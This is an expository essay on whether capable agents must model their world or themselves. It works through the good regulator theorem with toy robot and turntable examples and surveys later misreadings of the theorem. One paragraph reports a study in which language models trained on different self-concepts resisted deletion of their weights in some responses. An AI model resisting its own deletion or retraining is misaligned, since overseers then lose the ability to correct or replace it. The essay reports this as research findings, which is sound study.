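# What theorems show about whether capable agents must model themselves

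## What does it mean for an agent to model its world or itself?

In control theory and artificial intelligence, a model of a system is information from which the system's behaviour can be predicted. Engineers often build such models into machines on purpose. A line of theorems that began in 1970 addresses whether an agent that performs well must contain a model even if nobody put one there. The oldest is the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. More recently, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can infer how an environment works from the behaviour of an agent able to reach many multi-step goals in it.

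Some writers go further and argue that a capable agent must also model itself. The forum essay *Does robust agency require a self?* argues that agency can survive changing or hostile surroundings only if the agent actively maintains a self, though its author admits that the idea is speculative. A shorter argument for the same claim is that an agent that predicts the effects of its own actions already includes itself in the prediction.

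If every capable agent must model itself, then failing to find a self-model inside a capable trained network is evidence against the search method. Otherwise, the network may simply not have one. To decide which is true, we need to know what "model" and "itself" mean, and the literature uses both words in several ways.

### A robot with a battery

The agent is whatever selects the actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Take a battery-powered workshop robot that carries parts from a store to a bench. It is adapted from the can-collecting robot in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), and the probabilities used here are invented. The state of the robot's environment is its battery level, which can be high, low or flat. Its two actions are fetch and recharge. A fetch delivers one part unless the battery goes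 flat on the way, in which case a person has to carry the robot to its charger.

| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | fetch | high | 0.7 |
| high | fetch | low | 0.3 |
| low | fetch | low | 0.6 |
| low | fetch | flat | 0.4 |
| high or low | recharge | high | 1 |
| flat | either (rescue) | high | 1 |

These numbers make up the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action taken. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed and from its goal, if it has one. "Fetch on high, recharge on low" is a policy. Control theorists speak of a regulator or controller when the job is to keep some outcome steady or good.

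Two measures of performance recur in the theorems. One is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a variable is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. After a recharge, the battery level has entropy 0 because only one outcome is possible. After a fetch from high, its entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.88 bits. For Conant and Ashby, a good regulator keeps the entropy of an outcome as low as it can.

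Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines it as δ = 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability any policy could reach. Suppose the robot starts on high and has to deliver two parts without going flat. A policy that recharges whenever the battery is low succeeds for certain, so V* = 1. A policy that never recharges always makes the first delivery, then starts the second on high with probability 0.7 or on low with probability 0.3. It succeeds with probability 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so its regret is 0.12. For three parts, the same policy succeeds with probability 0.724, and its regret rises to about 0.28. The number of sub-goals an agent must achieve in sequence is called the goal depth. In this example, as in several of the theorems, increasing the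 depth reveals weaknesses that are harder to see with shallow goals.

### Four meanings of "has a model"

Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, even among people who build them. Across the theorems, "has a model" has at least four meanings, and proving that an agent has a model in one sense does not prove that it has one in the others.

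In the oldest sense, a model mirrors the system it models. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby had in mind a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, from the system to its model, so that the model behaves like a coarse-grained copy. Suppose the workshop keeps its parts on two shelves, so that three battery levels and two shelves make six combined states. A robot with a three-position internal flag that moves exactly when the battery level moves mirrors the battery but merges states that differ only in the shelf. An isomorphism merges no states, so it would need six internal states. This definition doesn't require the flag to predict anything or serve any purpose.

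Virgo and colleagues put an observer in place of the mirror. The observer assigns to each internal state x of the agent a set ψ(x) of environment states, and reads it as "the agent believes the environment is in one of these". If r(x) is the action the agent takes in state x, and u(x, s) is its next internal state after the sensor signal s, the assignment is consistent when

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

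The left side is the set of environment states that a careful reasoner could not rule out after taking that action and seeing that signal. The new belief must include all of these states, but it may also include others, because the definition allows forgetting.

Even with a broken battery gauge, the robot can avoid going flat by alternating between fetching and recharging. It holds no probabilities and needs only two internal states, "just charged" and "just back". An observer can interpret the first as the belief that the battery is high, and the second as the belief that it is either high or low. These beliefs update consistently, because a fetch from high ends in high or low and a recharge ends in high. Virgo and colleagues work with deterministic environments, but regard the extension to several possible outcomes as straightforward. They stress that such beliefs belong to the observer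 as much as to the machine, and that they can be trivial. A doorstop has one internal state, so an observer can credit it with one belief that never changes, and this counts as a model under the definition.

Richens and colleagues count as a world model any estimate of the transition probabilities whose error has a known bound. They recover one by querying the agent's policy, without access to its internals. For example, suppose the robot is on low and can bet either on delivering a part at once or on a fair coin. A robot with zero regret bets on the delivery, so an observer learns that the delivery succeeds at least half the time. A model that can be recovered this way is an implicit model, whether or not any internal part stores it separately. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

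People who study the insides of neural networks usually want more than that. They train a probe, a simple predictor that reads a chosen fact from the network's internal activations, and then they intervene on those activations. If a probe finds the battery level in the robot's network, a researcher can overwrite the activations to encode "low" while the battery is full. If the robot then heads for the charger, it was using those activations, and they count as a representation. If it keeps fetching, the probe has found information that the robot doesn't act on, at least at that point in the network.

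A model can be recoverable from an agent's policy without the agent using it internally, and vice versa. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations must encode whatever the policy encodes. But that information may be spread across the network or in a form that a simple probe can't read. Conversely, an agent may plan badly with an accurate model, in which case its choices would not reveal a model that a probe could find.

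### Four things a self-model can be about

A self-model is information that an agent holds about itself. This information can concern the agent's body, abilities, future choices or internal states.

Whether a model of the body counts as a self-model depends on where one draws the line around the agent. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors, joints and sensors. By that rule the robot's battery belongs to its environment, and the transition table above is purely a model of the world. The textbook section *Agents and Environments* defines an agent as a body plus a controller, which makes the same table partly a self-model. A theorem that establishes "a model of the environment" may therefore establish a model of the body too, because the body was defined as part of the environment. Engineers also build body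 models deliberately. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes the Consequence Engine, a component with which a robot models itself to predict the results of its own actions.

Abilities are facts about what the agent can do. The robot might hold an estimate of how often its gripper drops a part, or of the heaviest part it can lift. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats this sort of self-model as one component of a language-model agent's world model. It describes the self-model as covering the agent's capabilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty, and calls the self-models of present agents fragmentary.

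The transition function gives the consequences of recharging and of fetching, but no information about which the robot will choose the next time its battery is low. A stored plan would provide that information. According to *Agents and Environments*, an agent's memory can contain both a list of actions still to carry out and the steps it intends to take.

Finally, internal states are facts about the agent's own processing, such as a record in the robot's memory that its belief about the shelf is only a guess. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "self-referential cognition" for the capacity to represent or reason about one's own internal states and decisions, which combines this object with the previous one. But an agent can represent its decisions without representing its internal states, since the robot's queue of planned actions need not record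 how confident the robot is in its map.

For a language model, "itself" can refer to different things. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which one variant of a model was trained to identify with its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and another with its weights together with the tools, access and memory it acts through. Models trained on the wider definition rejected deletion of their weights in 19 to 70 per cent of responses, less often than the weights-only variant in four of the five models tested. If training can change what "itself" refers to this easily, researchers looking for a model's self-representation have to specify what it represents.

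*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts the standard agent of theory, which stands outside its environment and need not reason about itself, with an agent embedded in the world, which must treat itself as one more physical system made of parts. The robot's table fits the standard picture because it includes the battery but not the program that chooses the actions. *Does robust agency require a self?* treats the self as a process of self-production rather than as information, so even a sound argument that agency requires such a self would not settle whether agents must model themselves.

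### Enough for the job, or required by it?

With its gauge broken, the robot receives signals from the environment but cannot see the full state, a condition called partial observability. The classical remedy is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Right after charging, the robot's probability of being on high is 1. After one trip it is 0.7. After a second trip without going flat it is 0.49/0.88, or about 0.56, because 0.49 is the chance of staying on high through both trips and 0.88 is the chance of not going flat on either.

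Older results, which Nayebi traces to Sondik (1971) and Kaelbling et al. (1998), show that an optimal controller can be written as a function of the belief state. Belief states are therefore sufficient for optimal control, but the robot example shows that they aren't necessary. The robot's belief after n safe trips depends only on n, so a controller that counts trips and looks up an action in a list behaves exactly like one that does the probability calculation. The count carries information about the battery, but the robot has no transition function. Whoever wrote the list may have used 0.7 and 0.6, but the robot stores neither number.

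Proving necessity requires arguing in the other direction, from performance to structure. Results of this form are called selection theorems, a name from a research programme that John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out on the forum LessWrong in *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021). The programme asks what kinds of agent a selection process such as evolution, machine-learning training or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth describes a kind of agent by its "type signature", which specifies its components, what passes between them and the world, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. A theorem usually assumes part of the type signature and derives the rest. Coherence theorems, one of Wentworth's examples, show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility, but they assume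 that the agent interacts with its environment only through bets specified in advance. The equivalence is also only in behaviour, and Wentworth leaves open whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture.

In a mostly enthusiastic review below the post, a user called DragonGod objected that "agent" may be the wrong category for the programme, since the base versions of large language models are powerful but are not well described as agents.

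A selection theorem assumes that an agent is competent in some class of environments and draws a conclusion about the agent's structure. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has a bounded failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Their environments are finite and fully observed, with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. They conclude that the agent's policy determines an approximate transition function. The robot example gives a small version of such a theorem, which is not taken from any of these papers.

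Suppose the gauge is repaired, and the robot starts on high and must make three deliveries in four steps without going flat, which leaves one spare step. The best policy is to fetch on high and use the spare step to recharge the first time the gauge reads low. After the first fetch, the battery is still high with probability 0.7, and success is then certain. Otherwise the robot recharges and must make its last two trips back to back, which works with probability 0.88. Its total probability of success is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.964. A robot that ignores its gauge must fix its schedule in advance, and no fixed schedule succeeds with probability above 0.88. Its regret is therefore at least 1 − 0.88/0.964, or about 0.087, so any robot with lower regret on this goal must choose actions that depend on its battery level.

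The robot really does need information about its own body, but this result is very limited. The same policy stays optimal whatever probabilities between 0 and 1 replace the 0.7 and the 0.6, so the robot can succeed without knowing the transition function. A wire from the gauge and one bit recording whether the spare step is gone would be enough. Without the deadline, the robot would not even need the gauge, because it could recharge after every trip.

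Nayebi states the general principle that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. Although Nayebi does not draw this inference, it follows that a theorem can prove that competent agents must hold information about themselves, such as their abilities or future choices, only if it assumes competence at goals for which that particular information changes the best action.

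## What did Conant and Ashby prove in 1970?

The good regulator theorem is about performing one task as well as possible. By 1970 engineers often modelled a system before designing a regulator for it, but regarded the model as optional. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that it was necessary. They proved the much weaker result that a regulator with access to the exact state of a system never needs to randomise to make an outcome as predictable as possible. The proof is short and essentially correct. Most of the trouble comes from calling the resulting deterministic rule a model.

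### A state, an action and an outcome

Conant and Ashby illustrate their setup with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The regulator R consists of the variables in the hunter's brain. The system S consists of all the other variables in the movement of the bird and gun, and the outcome Z is a hit or a miss. Disturbances such as the wind, the light and the hunter's posture affect S.

In the proof, each state s has a fixed probability p(s), and a conditional distribution p(r | s) gives the probability that the regulator takes action r in state s. The outcome is a function of the action and the state, z = ψ(r, s), so the only sources of randomness are the state and the regulator's choice.

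Conant and Ashby first call a regulator good if the outcome always falls in a set G of desirable outcomes, such as hits. They then replace this criterion with the entropy H(Z) of the outcome Z, because entropy also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl. The proof does not use G. A regulator is instead optimal if no other p(r | s) gives a lower H(Z).

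By this standard, a hunter who misses every time is as good as one who hits every time, since both have an outcome entropy of 0. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) made the same point using the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clear the rubbish will sometimes fail, so it may leave the outcome less predictable than a regulator that does nothing. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby had defined success as minimal entropy and never equated it with utility.

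Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* suggests a charitable reading in which the desirable outcomes often form a narrow range and the hard part is confining Z to any narrow range at all. Wentworth thinks entropy is a tolerable choice for another reason, namely that one can construct an outcome variable whose entropy reflects how bad the result is. Wentworth concedes, however, that the 1970 proof does not cover this construction.

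### The proof, on a turntable

Suppose a part arrives on a turntable, rotated 0°, 120° or 240° from its proper position, each with probability 1/3. The regulator can turn the part back by 0°, 120° or 240°, and Z is the part's final position. This example and its variations below are invented.

| Action | Part arrives at 0° | Part arrives at 120° | Part arrives at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn back 0° | 0° | 120° | 240° |
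| turn back 120° | 240° | 0° | 120° |
| turn back 240° | 120° | 240° | 0° |

If the regulator always turns the part by the same angle, the three final positions are equally likely, so H(Z) = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it turns the part back by the angle at which it arrived, the part always ends at 0°, so H(Z) = 0.

The central lemma is that when an optimal regulator uses several actions in the same state, they all lead to the same outcome. To prove it, suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes r₁, which leads to z₁, and sometimes r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let P₁ and P₂ be the total probabilities of these outcomes across all states, labelled so that P₁ ≥ P₂. Now adjust the regulator so that in state s it takes r₁ a little more often and r₂ a little less often, which moves a probability δ from z₂ to z₁. Only two terms of the entropy change:

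−(P₁ + δ) log₂(P₁ + δ) − (P₂ − δ) log₂(P₂ − δ).

The derivative of this expression with respect to δ is log₂[(P₂ − δ)/(P₁ + δ)]. For any positive δ the fraction is less than 1, so the derivative is negative and the entropy falls. The original regulator was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose the regulator on the turntable turns the part back by the angle at which it arrived, except that when the part arrives at 0°, the regulator turns it back by 120° half the time. The part ends at 0° with probability 5/6 and at 240° with probability 1/6, so H(Z) is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator makes this mistake on only a quarter of arrivals at 0°, H(Z) falls to about 0.41 bits. If it never makes the mistake, H(Z) is 0.

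Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gets the same result from the concavity of entropy. Let P be the distribution of outcomes if the regulator always takes r₁ in state s, and Q the distribution if it always takes r₂ there, with its behaviour in other states unchanged. A regulator that takes r₁ with probability λ and r₂ otherwise produces the mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q. Concavity means that

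H(λP + (1 − λ)Q) ≥ λH(P) + (1 − λ)H(Q),

and the inequality is strict if P and Q differ and λ is neither 0 nor 1. The right side is an average of H(P) and H(Q), so it is at least as large as the smaller of them. Always taking the action with the smaller entropy therefore beats the mixture.

To keep the proof simple, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails for the turntable, because a regulator that always leaves the part at 120° produces the same outcome entropy as one that always leaves it at 0°. Harwood argues that the assumption is unnecessary, and the lemma does hold for each of these regulators separately.

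To prove the theorem, Conant and Ashby take any optimal regulator and, for each state, pick one of the actions it uses there and have it always take that action. By the lemma, the outcome in each state stays the same, so H(Z) is still minimal. The regulator's action is now a function of the state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model of S because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h".

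Conant and Ashby don't define "simplest" beyond saying that a rule made of ones and zeros is simplest "in an obvious sense". Thobani takes it to mean that H(R | S), the uncertainty that remains about the action once the state is known, is minimal. This quantity is 0 exactly when R is a function of S. On that reading, the simplest optimal regulator is a function of S almost by definition, and the lemma's real contribution is to show that removing the randomness leaves the regulator optimal. Thobani also doubts that the noiseless regulator is always simplest to design, since getting rid of the noise could take extra work.

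### A model that ignores the system

Now replace the turntable with a machine that can drop the part into a self-aligning jig or flip it over.

| Action | Part arrives at 0° | Part arrives at 120° | Part arrives at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop into jig | 0°, face up | 0°, face up | 0°, face up |
| flip over | 0°, face down | 120°, face down | 240°, face down |

The only regulator with zero entropy drops every part into the jig. Its rule is still a function of the state, since h(s) = "drop into jig" for every s, so it counts as a model of the part's position under the theorem. But the machine could do this without a sensor, and nobody could learn anything about the part by watching the machine.

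Thobani gives the example of a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest regulator fixes the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. This angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model that location in any interesting sense. Thobani concludes that the definition of a model is too permissive for the theorem to provide any evidence that good regulators need models in the ordinary sense.

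If a constant counts as a very coarse model, a homomorphism that merges all the system's states into one, then the claim that a regulator must be a model does not rule out a regulator that ignores its system.

### A good regulator that is not a model

The opposite case arises if the turntable can also turn a part forward by 120°, which has the same effect as turning it back by 240°.

| Action | Part arrives at 0° | Part arrives at 120° | Part arrives at 240° |
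|---|---|---|---|
| turn back 0° | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| turn back 120° | 240° | 0° | 120° |
| turn back 240° | 120° | 240° | 0° |
| turn forward 120° | 120° | 240° | 0° |

The regulator can now bring a part that arrives at 240° to 0° in two ways. Suppose it flips a coin to choose between them and matches every other angle as before. Every part still ends at 0°, so H(Z) = 0 and the regulator is optimal. But a part at 240° can lead to either of two actions, so the regulator's action is not a function of the state, and the regulator is not a model by Conant and Ashby's definition.

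The next table compares the three regulators. The last column gives the mutual information between S and R, which is how many bits an observer learns about the state by seeing only the action.

| Regulator | H(Z) | H(R \| S) | Function of S? | Information about S in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turntable, matching the angle | 0 | 0 | yes | 1.58 bits |
| always the jig | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| two-way turntable with a coin | 0 | 0.33 bits | no | 1.58 bits |

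The coin-flipping regulator never uses the same action for two different positions, so an observer can always work out from its action where the part was. An observer of the jig machine learns nothing about the part's position from its action. Yet Conant and Ashby's definition counts the jig machine as a model and excludes the coin-flipping regulator. Neither they nor the critics discussed here make this comparison, though it follows from the definition.

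### "Every", "isomorphic" and "must"

Conant and Ashby claim in their title that every good regulator is a model. The two-way turntable is a counterexample. They acknowledge such exceptions in a comment after the proof, writing that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the systems they regulate) and that those that are not models are all "unnecessarily complex". Virgo and colleagues therefore judge that the paper does not strictly prove its title's claim, even on its own terms.

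*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2022 forum post, errs in the other direction by dismissing the theorem as correct but trivial and claiming that the result holds for all optimal regulators, simple or not. The two-way turntable is a counterexample to the second claim too. If the regulator's input includes the result of the coin flip, two inputs with the same part position can lead to different actions, both of them optimal.

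In the abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator which is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be "isomorphic" with its system. If so, one could recover the state of the turntable, or of any other system, from the regulator, because an isomorphism merges no states. The paper's definition is looser. If σ(i) is the system's response to an input i and ρ(i) is the regulator's response to the same input, Conant and Ashby call the two isomorphic when there is a function h such that

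ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i.

*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that this makes a constant function "isomorphic" to everything. The relation also runs in only one direction, because the jig machine's action is a function of the part's position but not vice versa. The word "homomorphic" would have been defensible.

Conant and Ashby knew that the definition was a weak point. They survey several mathematical notions of similarity and remark that there seem to be as many possible definitions of isomorphism as of model. They also consider the worry that one could make the claim in their title true "simply by adjusting the definitions", and answer that this case is worth stating on its own. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but a reader of the abstract would expect a much stronger kind of similarity.

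The word "must" is also stronger than the proof supports. Conant and Ashby conclude that the brain must model its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival. But the proof applies only to regulators that reach the exact minimum of entropy. The turntable regulator that makes its mistake one time in four has an entropy of 0.41 bits, so the theorem does not constrain how its actions depend on the state. This matters for brains and trained networks, which rarely perform any task perfectly. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, allow their agents a bounded failure rate.

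Even specialists have struggled to tell what the paper claims. The mathematician John Baez tried to read it in 2016 and got stuck, as he explains in a passage quoted below Wentworth's post. He complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not clearly state the hypotheses and conclusion of their theorem, so he guessed at the theorem's main idea. Wentworth calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on any mathematics paper. He writes that the claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from information about them.

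Even a paper that states the 1970 result accurately can pass on the confusion. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which develops a different theorem about regulators, includes a table with an accurate formal statement of the result, limited to the simplest regulators that minimise H(Z). The same table also gives an informal version, in which every good regulator "is (contains) a model of the system".

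### What the regulator has to be given

Wentworth's main technical objection concerns what the regulator can observe. When Conant and Ashby introduce their setup, the regulator receives information about the disturbances, either directly or through their effects on S. They illustrate the difference with a cow. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain responds by generating heat. In a cold wind, however, the skin usually detects the cold first, and the cow warms itself before its blood cools.

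The proof omits these differences. The regulator can use any p(r | s), so it can respond to the exact state of the system. Wentworth argues that Conant and Ashby replaced their original problem with an easier one without saying so. They do note that the proof leaves out the regulator's inputs, but present this as a strength, because the theorem then applies however the regulator gets its information.

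The theorem doesn't apply if the regulator's information is incomplete. Suppose the turntable's angle sensor is right 90 per cent of the time and gives each of the two wrong readings 5 per cent of the time. A regulator that acts on each reading as if it were correct leaves the part at 0° with probability 0.9 and at each other position with probability 0.05, so H(Z) is about 0.57 bits. Its action is not a function of the part's true position, because the same position can produce three different readings. With this sensor, a regulator's action is a function of the true position only if the regulator always takes the same action, which makes H(Z) 1.58 bits. The best regulator is therefore not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, and it can't be simplified into one without increasing the entropy.

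With a perfect sensor, the theorem is easy to satisfy, because the sensor supplies everything the regulator is supposed to have modelled. Wentworth notes that a regulator could be the identity function, which returns the state unchanged, and still count as a model. The original turntable is very close to this. Its regulator could be a wire that carries the measured angle to a motor, which turns the part back by that amount.

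Wentworth believes that Conant and Ashby intended a slightly better version, in which the regulator receives some other input X, such as a photograph of the part, from which it could work out S exactly. The same proof then shows that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it first worked out the angle from the photograph and then chose its action from the angle alone. The regulator need not actually work out the angle, because a lookup table that lists the correct turn for each possible photograph would behave identically. Wentworth also proves stronger theorems under extra conditions, including one in which the regulator has to store information before it learns which task it faces.

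### A result about behaviour

In Harwood's account, the modest result that survives is that a regulator is a deterministic function of the system state if it achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy and does not randomise needlessly. Harwood stresses that this result is behavioural, meaning that it concerns the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs. It shows nothing about the regulator's internal structure, except that the structure must be able to produce that behaviour.

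A commenter on Harwood's post objected that the theorem does not fit even a room thermostat, which measures the temperature it controls, whereas the theorem's regulator never observes the outcome Z. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model, interesting because optimisation is closely related to reducing entropy, but probably useless for most practical control problems. This seems right, but a result of that kind falls far short of showing that engineers must use models.

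The function h also contains very little of what a world model would need, because predicting what an action will do requires ψ, the table of outcomes. On the original turntable, matching the angle would still be optimal if all six entries in which the part does not end at 0° were replaced with any other outcomes. So a regulator can follow this rule without any information about what its other actions would do. Thobani describes the same gap more generally, saying that a model should make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. A function from states to actions need not involve any predictions.

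Nothing in the setup gives the regulator a model of itself. Conant and Ashby define S as the rest of the system, excluding the regulator's own variables, and h takes only S as input. The hunter's posture can affect the best action, but posture belongs to S because the regulator is the hunter's brain and the body lies outside it. The regulator's abilities appear in the proof only as the list of available actions and the outcomes that ψ assigns to them, and the regulator doesn't have to store either. The proof treats the regulator's behaviour as a single event R, so the regulator has no later choices to predict.

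Adding the regulator's own variables to S would not produce a theorem about self-models. The proof keeps p(s) fixed, changes p(r | s), and compares the resulting entropies. If S included the process that selects the regulator's action, changing the regulator could also change p(s), and the comparison would no longer be valid. Conant and Ashby do not discuss this case. Even with the most generous definition of a model, then, their theorem does not support the claim that a good regulator must model itself.

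## What has the good regulator theorem been wrongly used to show?

Conant and Ashby's paper is far better known for its title than for its proof. It has over 1,700 citations, according to the forum post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby were the first to claim more than the theorem proves. They claim in their abstract that to be "successful and efficient as a regulator for survival", a brain must form models of its environment "in learning".

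### The brain corollary

"Successful" corresponds to the proof's condition of minimal outcome entropy, and "efficient" to its condition of no needless randomness. Whether any brain meets these conditions is an empirical question. "For survival" fits less well, because survival means staying within a tolerable range, and the proof ignores which outcomes are tolerable. A heart rate that stays at zero would meet the entropy condition even though the animal is dead.

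The theorem does not support the words "in learning", because its proof compares finished regulators. On the original turntable, with three arrival angles and three possible turns, there are 3³ = 27 deterministic rules. All of them are functions of the part's position, so all count as models under the 1970 definition, including a rule that turns every part by the same angle. Only three bring the entropy to zero, by sending every part to the same final angle (0°, 120° or 240°). A machine that tries the rules one by one and keeps the best therefore has a "model" before it has learned anything, and learning replaces that model with another. This example is not in the 1970 paper, but it follows from the definition.

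Conant and Ashby come closest to discussing learning when they consider a system whose statistics drift slowly. They expect the best mapping to change too, so that the regulator needs "a time-varying model". The turntable regulator doesn't need one, since matching the angle stays optimal however often each angle comes up. When the best mapping does change, they don't explain how a regulator would find the new one.

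Conant and Ashby hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" from which experimenters could learn what to look for in the brain, much as hydraulic engineers can work out what a heart ought to do. The proof implies that a maximally successful and simple brain would respond identically whenever the relevant state was the same. An experimenter could test this, but a positive result would not show that the brain predicts anything. In their closing discussion, Conant and Ashby limit the theorem to regulators that meet its qualifications, but they omit this limit from their last sentence and say there is no longer any question that the brain "must" model its environment.

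Later authors overstep the proof in five main ways, and several combine them.

### Dropping the simplicity condition

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a 2021 review, restates it without that condition, as the claim that every good regulator must be "isomorphic with that system". *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) attributes to Conant and Ashby the claim that every good regulator "must contain a good approximation of that system". The turntable that chooses between two equivalent turns by flipping a coin is a counterexample to the first claim, read in the sense the proof would need to support. It also shows that the proof cannot establish the second claim.

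Alicea and colleagues also describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system, but the jig machine regulates perfectly even though it responds to three positions with the same action.

Omitting the condition does little harm when an engineer is designing a regulator, because the engineer can always remove the randomness. It matters more when someone uses the theorem as evidence about an existing brain or network, because evolution or training may leave behind randomness that doesn't worsen performance.

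### Reading a function of the state as a predictive model

A more serious overstep appears in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Citing Conant and Ashby, the paper claims that a decision-maker "must have a good model of the environment", and that only then can it work out the effects of its interventions. But the theorem only gives a rule that assigns actions to states, and that rule need not contain any information about what the actions do. The paper earlier describes decision-making as a mapping from sensed inputs to interventions, which is roughly as much as the theorem supports. It also acknowledges that sensors almost never capture the whole environment. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most real decision-makers, because it assumes a regulator that can respond to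 the exact state.

Virgo and colleagues explain the gap with a distinction between being a model and having one, which they take from Seth and Tsakiris's *Being a beast machine* (2018). A regulator is a model if it mirrors the system, and has one if its internal states encode beliefs about the system. Conant and Ashby wrote that a regulator must "be" a model, but many later authors write "have" or "contain" instead. This change adds a claim about internal states that the 1970 proof does not cover.

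Theories of the predictive brain need the stronger claim. The best known is the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which starts from the observation that living things stay within the limited range of states in which they can survive. The surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, and surprise averaged over time is entropy, the same quantity that Conant and Ashby minimise for outcomes. An organism cannot compute surprise directly. According to the theory, it instead minimises free energy,

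F = −log p(o | m) + D,

where o is a sensory signal and m is a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce such signals. D measures the error in the organism's estimate of those causes. Since D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise.

*The Markov blankets of life* (2018), which Friston co-wrote, uses this inequality to argue that a system which minimises entropy by reducing its uncertainty about hidden causes "must have a model" of the regularities it expects. It describes this conclusion as "entirely consistent with" the good regulator theorem. The two conclusions sound alike, but neither supports the other. F has no value until someone specifies m, so the paper's argument assumes a generative model from the start, while Conant and Ashby's H(Z) involves no such model.

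Friston also makes a separate argument, based on Markov blankets, in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). A Markov blanket is the set of boundary states through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. Each blanket state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state, and pairing these gives a map from internal states to external ones. Conant and Ashby's mapping runs the other way, from the system to the regulator's action, and it may assign the same action to every state of the system.

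The weakness of the 1970 proof therefore does not refute the free energy principle, which has to be judged on its own assumptions. For the same reason, *The Algorithmic Regulator* goes too far when it says the regulator theorem "underpins" predictive theories of the brain. Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to remove approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 argument, but they don't know whether their result relates to it in any precise way.

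People who write about the principle have not settled whose model m is. *Living models or life modelled?* (van Es, 2020) argues that these models are only scientific tools and that organisms do not use them. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* states the theorem loosely but is also careful on this point, saying that a living system behaves "as if" it used a generative model.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (Zhuravlev, 2026) drops that "as if" partway through its argument. The paper is set in a speculative cosmology in which the universe is a network updated by rewriting rules, and "observers" are persistent parts of the network. It states the simplicity condition correctly, then uses the newer theorem of Virgo and colleagues to conclude that such observers "can be interpreted as maintaining internal models". The next section assumes that they must model their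 environment and derives the only learning rule they could use. But a doorstop, which doesn't learn, can also be interpreted as having a model, so the interpretation doesn't imply that observers have a learning rule at all. Zhuravlev's definition of a persistent observer already includes an internal model with adjustable parameters, so the theorem isn't needed to obtain one.

### From a single action to feedback and learning

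In the proof, one state and one action produce one outcome. Conant and Ashby focus on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, as the cow's skin does, and say only that "much of what we say" also holds for regulators that respond only to the resulting error. After the proof, they apply the theorem to both kinds without that qualification.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) follows them. It says a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", but the proof's setup excludes thermostats because they sense the outcome they regulate. In the rest of the passage, the paper criticizes people who use the theorem to argue for machine consciousness, because a necessary condition for regulation is not a sufficient condition for experience. That objection is sound, but it doesn't depend on the theorem showing that regulation requires an internal model, a claim the paper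 grants "entirely".

Alicea and colleagues add still more, describing a good regulator as one that keeps the system within a stable range through "closed-loop (recursive) feedback and self-evaluation" while an observer continually checks how well it is regulating. Chin and colleagues place their decision-maker in a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and require it to consider future effects.

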